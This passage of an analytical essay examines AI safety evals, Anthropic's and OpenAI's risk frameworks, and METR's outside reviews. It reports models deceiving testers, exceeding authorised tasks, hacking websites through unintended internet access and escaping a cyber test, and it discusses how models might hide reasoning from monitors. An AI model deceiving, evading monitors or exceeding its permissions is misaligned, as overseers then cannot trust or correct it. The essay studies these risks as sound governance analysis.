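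The essay is more convincing about how evals gain credibility than about how much authority has moved. It quotes companies and agencies but does not trace a particular decision that has passed from a privacy regulator to an AI company. Formal standards are also a less democratic model than the contrast implies. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industry has often had an outsized role in writing them, and that since about 1980 small groups of companies have sometimes skipped the wider deliberation. Subject experts might not agree with each other either. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed held repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling because even psychiatric clinicians disagreed about which answers were harmful.

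The benchmarks disagree most about privacy, political campaigning and hate, where lawyers, election officials and the people affected know things that AI researchers don't. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to settle what a system should achieve before anyone writes the test, and to involve subject experts and the public in both stages. They do not think making evals resemble standards would remove the politics. But a recorded vote on whether a vague answer counts as harm would at least let people see who made the decision and object to it.

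In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht supports evals as a basis for policy but fears that they will lose their authority. Some donors fund both organisations that run evals and nominally independent groups that lobby for laws requiring them, which lets opponents allege a conflict of interest. Testers also have reasons to favour dramatic results. A finding that a model can scheme against its users attracts press coverage and may even help the developer by making the model sound powerful.

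Leicht adds that people often interpret the same finding in opposite ways. If a model deceives its testers after they have pressed it to pursue a goal at any cost, worried readers conclude that it can deceive, while sceptics reply that the testers prompted the deception. Companies also release models alongside alarming results, nothing happens, and everyone gets used to ignoring such results. Leicht wants each eval to produce a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release, so that people could later judge whether the warning was justified. He offers arguments but no data, though supporters and opponents of nuclear power similarly drew opposite lessons from the probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study. A recommendation would also make testers answerable for a judgment about acceptable risk, which many of them might prefer to leave to others.

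### Contradicting a company

Imperfect public tests may still be much better than none. Waxman's estimate was wrong by a factor of 34, and the inventory that replaced it was full of estimates and gaps, but nobody needed precise figures to see that the industry had been too complacent. Safety benchmarks can likewise reveal extreme cases. If a company claimed that its model had strong safeguards, but the model ranked beside models altered to comply with nearly every request, the company would have to explain the discrepancy, whichever scorer a critic used.

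Outsiders can also run public benchmarks without the company's permission when the model is available to download. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could question five benchmarks because the prompts and scoring methods were public. One developer in the interview study thought safety benchmarks could help hold companies to account "in a way that is not influenced by their own model development". Internal tests may be more realistic, but outsiders usually can't repeat them, and even an outside review may be published with passages redacted.

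Publishing an AI test can make it less reliable, whereas publishing the number of pounds a plant released does not make the next year's pounds harder to count. Once a benchmark's questions are public, they may enter the data that companies use to train new models, which can then do well because they have seen the questions before. One developer told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until he shares it, and he gives each of his datasets an estimated expiry date.

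Esposito and Zhang (2026) conclude in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that testers should keep the current questions private but publish how they write, choose and score them. They also want independent oversight and public money, because a private producer bears the full cost of good new questions but receives only part of the benefit. Keeping only the questions private is a sensible compromise for a test of knowledge or skill. It is less satisfactory when people disagree about what counts as harm, because they may need to read the questions to judge whether the test is fair. A wholly secret test, such as the US government's classified one, gives them even less information.

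### A resident and a citizen

Suppose a woman living near a chemical plant in 1999 and a man worried about a new chatbot in 2026 each want to use a published number.

| | Resident with a pollution figure | Citizen with a safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Why it exists | The law requires the plant to report each year | Often because a company or researcher chose to publish it |
| What it measures | Estimated pounds of a named chemical from a named plant | Share of test answers that a scorer judged unsafe |
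| What she or he can compare | The same plant over time, and other plants that report | Other models tested with the same prompts, scorer and settings |
| How to check it | Ask how the plant made its estimate, or monitor the air | Repeat the test, if the questions, scorer and model are all available |
| What to do next | Press the plant, the state regulator or a newspaper | Use another model, or ask a legislator to act |

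The resident's figure is crude, and without a toxicologist she may worry about the wrong chemical. But she knows her neighbours and which managers to confront, and a state regulator may already have power over the plant's permits. If the plant cuts its emissions, she breathes less of the chemical. The citizen can avoid a chatbot that gives him bad advice, which helps if he is worried about his own use. But switching to another product doesn't protect him if he fears that a stranger will use the model to attack his town's water supply.

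A legislature could make AI safety benchmarks more like pollution disclosure by requiring every developer to test its models on the same prompts with the same scorer, publish the results for each kind of harm, and state how many people use each model. Somebody would have to keep writing new prompts and deciding what counts as an unsafe answer, and the developers would have good reason to want a say in both.

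## Company thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers rely mainly on their own tests and their own safety frameworks when deciding whether to release a model. Public benchmarks seldom determine the decision. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

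### If-then commitments

Anthropic's first policy tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered the more dangerous ones the company expected next. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

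Anthropic implied that it would stop training and releasing more capable models if the safeguards were not ready in time. It described the policy as a public commitment to measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version of the policy widened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding.

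The early policy also set some fixed numbers. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and leave a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in the effective computing power used for training. After a year, the company reviewed its own compliance and found four lapses. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and, in one field, not designing the tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and dropped the margin because nobody could predict it reliably.

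Both changes are defensible, but each loosened a rule that Anthropic had failed to meet. The same revision, in October 2024, ended the practice of specifying tests in advance, which had been the most mechanical part of the policy and had lasted about a year. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold, using whatever evidence seemed best. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve them beforehand.

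### The zone of ambiguity

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having shown that any of its models needed them. It could no longer make a good case that there was a low risk of a model helping to produce biological weapons, and it decided not to wait for proof that the risk was high.

Anthropic (2026) called this predicament a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. But the results didn't establish that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon, because answering questions about a pathogen is different from growing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

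A hypothetical trial shows how this can happen. Ten of fifty novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and five of another fifty complete it without. The model may have doubled the success rate, but if it made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 13% of the time. A larger trial could settle the question, but the results might come months after the company had replaced the model.

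The strongest point in favour of the first policy is that Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself, so inconclusive evidence led to more protection. In the benzene case, the burden lay with the regulator.

The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for weapons content. They also included tighter controls on data leaving the company and rewards for anyone who could get around the classifiers. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped devise such policies in 2023, believes the company would not have built such strong defences without the policy. Building them required help from many departments with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal made it harder for those departments to refuse. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

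Anthropic could afford ASL-3 partly because of how it defined the standard. Earlier in May 2025, it had excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security had to stop, having previously excluded only those working for a state. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model. The next level would have cost far more because it was likely to require defences against governments.

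### Version 3.0 and the dropped promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the implied promise to pause. It changed safeguards it had presented as its own obligations, including security against theft by state-level attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in place.

Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and one company could not meet the higher levels alone. A RAND study of how to protect AI models had described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

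Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also objected that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down unilaterally. He thought this would badly damage the company and do little for public safety. He felt that this put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models fell short of the threshold, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think their decisions had been unreasonable, but he wanted people to be able to describe a risk without triggering a penalty.

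An entry Anthropic (2026) had added to its policy log two weeks earlier makes this pressure easy to imagine. Under the old rules, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company would then have to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the danger that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It wrote a report on the danger anyway, so that compliance would not depend on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments". The new policy then abolished the threshold. Karnofsky had been pressing for a rewrite for a year, so Opus 4.6 probably did not prompt it.

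The German banks had a similar incentive to underestimate their risk, and the Basel Committee later limited what a bank could gain from a low estimate. Anthropic removed the penalty and continued to make the estimate itself. It could instead have kept the penalty and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed the pressure Karnofsky described, though not his objection to pausing alone. Anthropic says no well-established organisation yet does this kind of review.

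Version 3.0 replaced the promise with two kinds of document. Risk reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. They also cover some models that only employees use. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company commits to publishing its progress towards them.

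Anthropic grades that progress itself. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal in October, almost three months early, based on its own comparison. The goal was specific enough that an outsider could repeat the comparison if Anthropic supplied the data.

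### Moving the AI research threshold

The threshold that matters most for Anthropic's future obligations concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. If models can greatly speed up the development of their successors, other dangers could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic has defined this threshold five times in less than two years.

| Date | Version | Definition |
|---|---|---|
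| October 2024 | 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | One level: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The same, but explicitly about AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress, but not if overall progress is steady or slowing |

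Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains what doubling the pace of progress means. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit of it three times as productive, the combined increase is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily achieve this, because they might all be waiting for the same chips.

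The July revision, version 3.4, settled how the threshold applies when progress would have slowed without AI. To cross it, progress must be twice as fast as both the expected pace without AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year on some index, and a chip shortage would now hold human researchers to 5. If AI tools brought the pace back up to 10, they would double the expected pace but not cross the threshold, because progress would have to reach 20 to double the earlier pace as well.

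Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's original purpose. But someone worried about AI systems taking over research from the people who supervise them would want to know when AI accounted for half of all progress, regardless of how much total progress there was. Choosing between these definitions therefore means deciding which of the two dangers the threshold should detect.

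The threshold constrains the same people who make that choice. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors. The same two people approve each risk report and decide whether development and release can continue. The board and the Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

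### Replies to Karnofsky

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to support it, with reservations. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and argue that its contribution to the danger was small, or admit that it would not pause and offer more openness instead. They preferred the last, because commitments a company won't keep are misleading. They also doubted Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy.

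Williams and Freund object that the promise was useful even if nobody expected Anthropic to honour it fully. Breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while publishing a report that describes high risk and justifies release probably will not. Keeping it would have been a sacrifice, and therefore a believable signal that the company thought the danger was real. Other developers had copied Anthropic's policy and might now copy its retreat without matching its added openness. Williams and Freund also suggest modest commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

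Karnofsky thought a pause would be a poor signal while the evidence was ambiguous, because it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money. Reasonable people can disagree about this political prediction, but it reveals a weakness in the original plan. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. That can happen only if outsiders accept that the company has crossed it, and even the people running the biology tests had not found them convincing.

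The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to how easily the rules change. He now takes such policies "seriously" but no longer literally. He expects developers to find a reason to ignore a technical crossing of a threshold if it looks harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has crossed no threshold. He would let companies relax a rule when they have good evidence, but thinks they should sometimes obey a rule they have come to regard as foolish. Otherwise, an if-then commitment adds little to whatever the company would decide at the time.

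### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic piloted risk reports before it required them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, began with the same risk. In April, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it was higher than for earlier models.

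The second full report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), raised the rating to "low". Its 186 pages cover models in use by 15 July. Anthropic defines "misalignment" roughly as reasoning inside a model that could affect what the model does and that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The report distinguishes known faults from unknown ones. Unknown faults may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing in conditions so narrow that testers could miss them.

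Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. Four are that its models probably cannot do much in secret, that the faults it knows about do little harm, that an unknown pervasive fault is very unlikely, and that harm from context-dependent faults is low. Two more are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent faults and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a pervasive fault. The last two are that it has considered enough ways for things to go wrong and that the risk of someone deliberately building in a fault is low.

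For each kind of fault, the structure resembles the calculations in the Reactor Safety Study: the chance that the fault exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. With invented figures, a 1% chance of an unknown pervasive fault, a 10% chance that it would lead to catastrophe, and safeguards that work half the time give

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

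However, the factors may not be independent. A model that was good at hiding its reasoning would be harder to test and to monitor. If hidden ability raised the first factor to 5% and let the model defeat the safeguards 90% of the time, the result would be 0.0045, nine times as high. Nuclear engineers would call this a common-cause failure. Anthropic acknowledges that if it is wrong about its models' ability to act in secret, many of its other claims fail too.

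According to thezvi, the eight claims led Anthropic to a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The final rating therefore reflected Anthropic's judgment about how far to trust the argument, which is probably the right way to use such an argument. It also means a critic who refuted one claim could not work out what the new rating should be.

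The incidents weaken the claims about safeguards. thezvi notes that in one set of tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after trouble at OpenAI led it to review its records. He asks how the company can be confident of catching a model that is trying to hide. He also doubts the claim that Anthropic has considered enough dangers, since a company that plans for eight named routes to disaster will look well prepared for those eight. Version 3.0 of the policy had removed references to cyber operations, previously a capability under assessment, and the August report has no separate category for them.

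Anthropic had also revised two thresholds since the February report. In May it narrowed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. The revised AI research threshold took effect on 8 July, one week before the date the report covers.

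According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that threshold was already hard to assess because the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to distinguish between models. An unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5. But its lead on a general index of capability was only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low". The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with that rating, but wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

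### Declaring the threshold met

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It had warned in its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the AI research threshold, and it announced in an amendment on 10 November that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that no existing model had reached the threshold, so Anthropic based the announcement on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold but called the finding uncertain. Zinner notes that the assessment and the announcement can both be true.

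Karnofsky had predicted that staff would find it easier to admit such things once an admission no longer threatened to stop the company, and the announcement is some evidence that he was right. Another possible explanation is securities law, because a company that hides an important risk from investors can face expensive lawsuits. At this threshold, version 3.4 calls for tighter security, fuller records of AI development and outside review of risk reports. It requires delay only in narrow cases, for instance if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

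On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Neither Anthropic's critics nor Karnofsky would have expected a pause after the company dropped its implied promise in February. Since April, its policy had explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it thought fit. It can presumably resume releases on the same basis, and investors who had just paid more than $81 billion for its shares have reason to hope it will.

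### Is an argument easier to challenge than a line?

Anthropic's thresholds never quite let outsiders see for themselves when the company had crossed one, which is the argument for having fixed thresholds. "Entry-level researcher" is a description, and the company decided whether a model matched it. But the old policy did state what would happen if a model crossed a threshold, so employees and journalists could demand that specific consequence. Under version 3.4, they can demand an explanation, and for most dangers the company can give one and proceed.

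But the explanations have been unusually revealing. The August report disclosed Model 2, the tests with open internet access, and a failure in the safeguards Anthropic had activated in May 2025. For eleven months, the weapons filters did not cover conversations with the company's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of these conversations at 133 million. A company reporting only whether it was above or below a threshold would not have had to disclose any of this. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, any of whom can report a breach of the policy anonymously.

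On balance, argued judgment has made Anthropic more accountable for its reasoning but less accountable for what it does next. Critics can now explain why a claim is weak, as thezvi did, but they can't point to a decision that must change if they are right. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about the company's risk-taking with more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Its organisers, who had no formal way to contest a threshold, released it the day before the share sale, when bad publicity might cost the company most.

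When Anthropic called lists of required controls "overly rigid", it was asking for the kind of trust that American accountants had once wanted. Regulators could insist that the accountants use standard categories, whereas Anthropic put its new policy into effect the same day.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

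Under the 2025 framework, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, can accept or reject it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

| Decision | Anthropic under version 3.4 | OpenAI under the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Company specialists | Company specialists |
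| Running it | Mostly company staff | Mostly company staff |
| Setting the threshold | Two executives propose, the board approves | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Acting on the result | The same two executives, sometimes with the board and Trust | The chief executive or his delegate |
| Challenging it | Staff, the board, and the Trust, which can request outside review | The Safety Advisory Group and the board |

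OpenAI has also had trouble ruling out dangers. In December 2025, seven months after Anthropic's precaution, it began planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. The following August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by restricting its research systems, pausing the company's largest planned training run of its kind and rewriting its safety rules.

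Some of OpenAI's commitments are now also legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from the Preparedness Framework, to meet new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond the law. OpenAI therefore remains free to revise any commitment the law does not require.

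### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had abandoned the release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

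This is good evidence that internal tests can do more than justify decisions a company has already made. A finished model is expensive, and competitors were releasing new ones every few weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. The people who design and interpret alignment tests evidently had enough influence to disrupt a commercial schedule.

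The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted more sharply. Customers do not want an AI agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A model that served paying customers perfectly but helped a few of them attack a waterworks would be a harder test of the company's restraint. Astra's faults also lay outside the three capabilities for which the 2025 framework set thresholds, so OpenAI could act only because it was willing to use its judgment. This supports Karnofsky's view that fixed thresholds may miss what matters.

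In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Training may have removed the tendency to deceive, or it may have taught the model to behave well on tests like the ones its predecessor failed. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the results for both models, the standard they had to meet, and some new tests that OpenAI had not used in training. A company can also keep using a model internally after deciding not to release it. Anthropic never planned to release Model 2, but its researchers use it, and the company regards sabotage during internal use as one of the main routes to catastrophe.

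No regulator ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If the chief executive had released it over Jain's objections, under the framework only the board could have overruled him. Both companies say publicly that they should not hold this authority alone. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

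## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Since 2025 Anthropic has invited METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to review the company's arguments about risk. Until then METR had mainly tested models. Its best-known measure is the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR ran its early tests for companies under non-disclosure agreements, and later said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

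Someone who tests a model chooses the question, while someone who reviews a company's risk report starts from the company's argument and has to notice what is missing, including facts that only the company knows. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) planned to go further and regularly assess each company as a whole, not one model at a time. METR's website lists later projects that include attempts to defeat the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents.

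### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic's pilot report put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low". From 20 August 2025 a small METR team read the unredacted draft, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below one of its thresholds. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability or to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

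One of Anthropic's initial answers was that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that is penalized for suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing the finished model would probably not have revealed this.

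Other answers were harder to check. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought the model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in writing. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. After Anthropic dealt with many of these, the published version listed 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had the right to check the review before publication and changed nothing. It also asked METR to publicly assess its redactions, and METR found them reasonable.

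### A survey of sixteen employees

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published one version of its review for the report Anthropic had released and another for a corrected draft. METR did the same in May with the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research. Anthropic had called the risk of a catastrophe from such AI "very low". That claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative.

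The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have looked the same whether all 16 people had put the chance at 1% or at 45%, which is not a very low risk.

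Five people first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But because the company followed up only on the worrying answers, the follow-up could reduce their number but not increase it.

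METR also objected to the reasoning, arguing that models could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its own claim.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That is reasonable evidence, but the months of use came only after Anthropic had released the model. A reviewer who depends on such evidence can only confirm a decision to release a model after the company has made it.

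For this review, METR saw the survey questions, an internal critique and some of Anthropic's data on the pace of its own research. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and wrote a second, slightly milder review on that assumption, but advised readers to use the original.

### Low risk for an uncomfortable reason

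METR published the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. It covered the part of Anthropic's August report on misaligned models and relied only on the company's internal version of that report. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the company's models were still limited, and not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

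A rating that depends on models' limited ability goes out of date as they improve. Examples that appeared only in the internal report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

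### Is Anthropic speeding up?

METR had much better access for the two documents it published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, it had a team inside Anthropic equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

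The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

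METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

That share matters because of how Anthropic defines its AI research threshold. One way to cross it is for progress to be at least twice as fast as both the earlier pace and the pace to expect without AI. Set the earlier pace at 1 and suppose that a fifth of the extra speed would have come anyway. With METR's central estimate, progress is

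1.9 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.6

times as fast as it would be without AI. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives

2.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × 1.8) ≈ 2.1.

The central estimate falls just short on the first comparison and further short on the second, while the top of the interval passes both. An estimate this uncertain can't settle whether a company has crossed such a threshold. METR had read the private version of the risk report and the other internal data before it wrote in its companion review that the July models were low-risk but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met, but its prospectus had already warned of this, so the review may have had little influence on the declaration.

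### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its broadest conclusions and say where they depended on missing information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

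Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help other companies speed up too, which is the danger METR was studying. But it also means that the best evidence of the danger is a trade secret. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time, and outsiders who can't see the missing passages can't judge how much each motive influenced the redactions.

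The loss is greater because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Outside statisticians and economists might have read it differently. Instead, they have to rely on METR's judgment, much as Victorian actuaries asked the public to rely on theirs.

The public version of the August risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It omitted how close the estimate was to 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied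 1.97. The public wording would have been equally true of 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz treats this as one of METR's central conclusions and complains about the redactions surrounding it (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement). The finding is alarming, and a sceptic would want to know where METR looked for bottlenecks.

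Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) why this kind of secrecy is harmful. She argues that the public has to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published work, since competition and the law make private exchanges difficult. Scientists outside the industry might weigh speed against safety differently, because they stand to lose from a catastrophe but don't share the profits. Published evidence also lets people see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

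Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet. An auditor checks definite claims against a standard, and she finds the companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague for that. She would rather evaluators formed their own hypotheses and gathered evidence, as METR did when it investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She thinks a careful reader can interpret METR's report on the incident about as well as she can. People outside the two organisations could not interpret the November assessment as well as those inside them.

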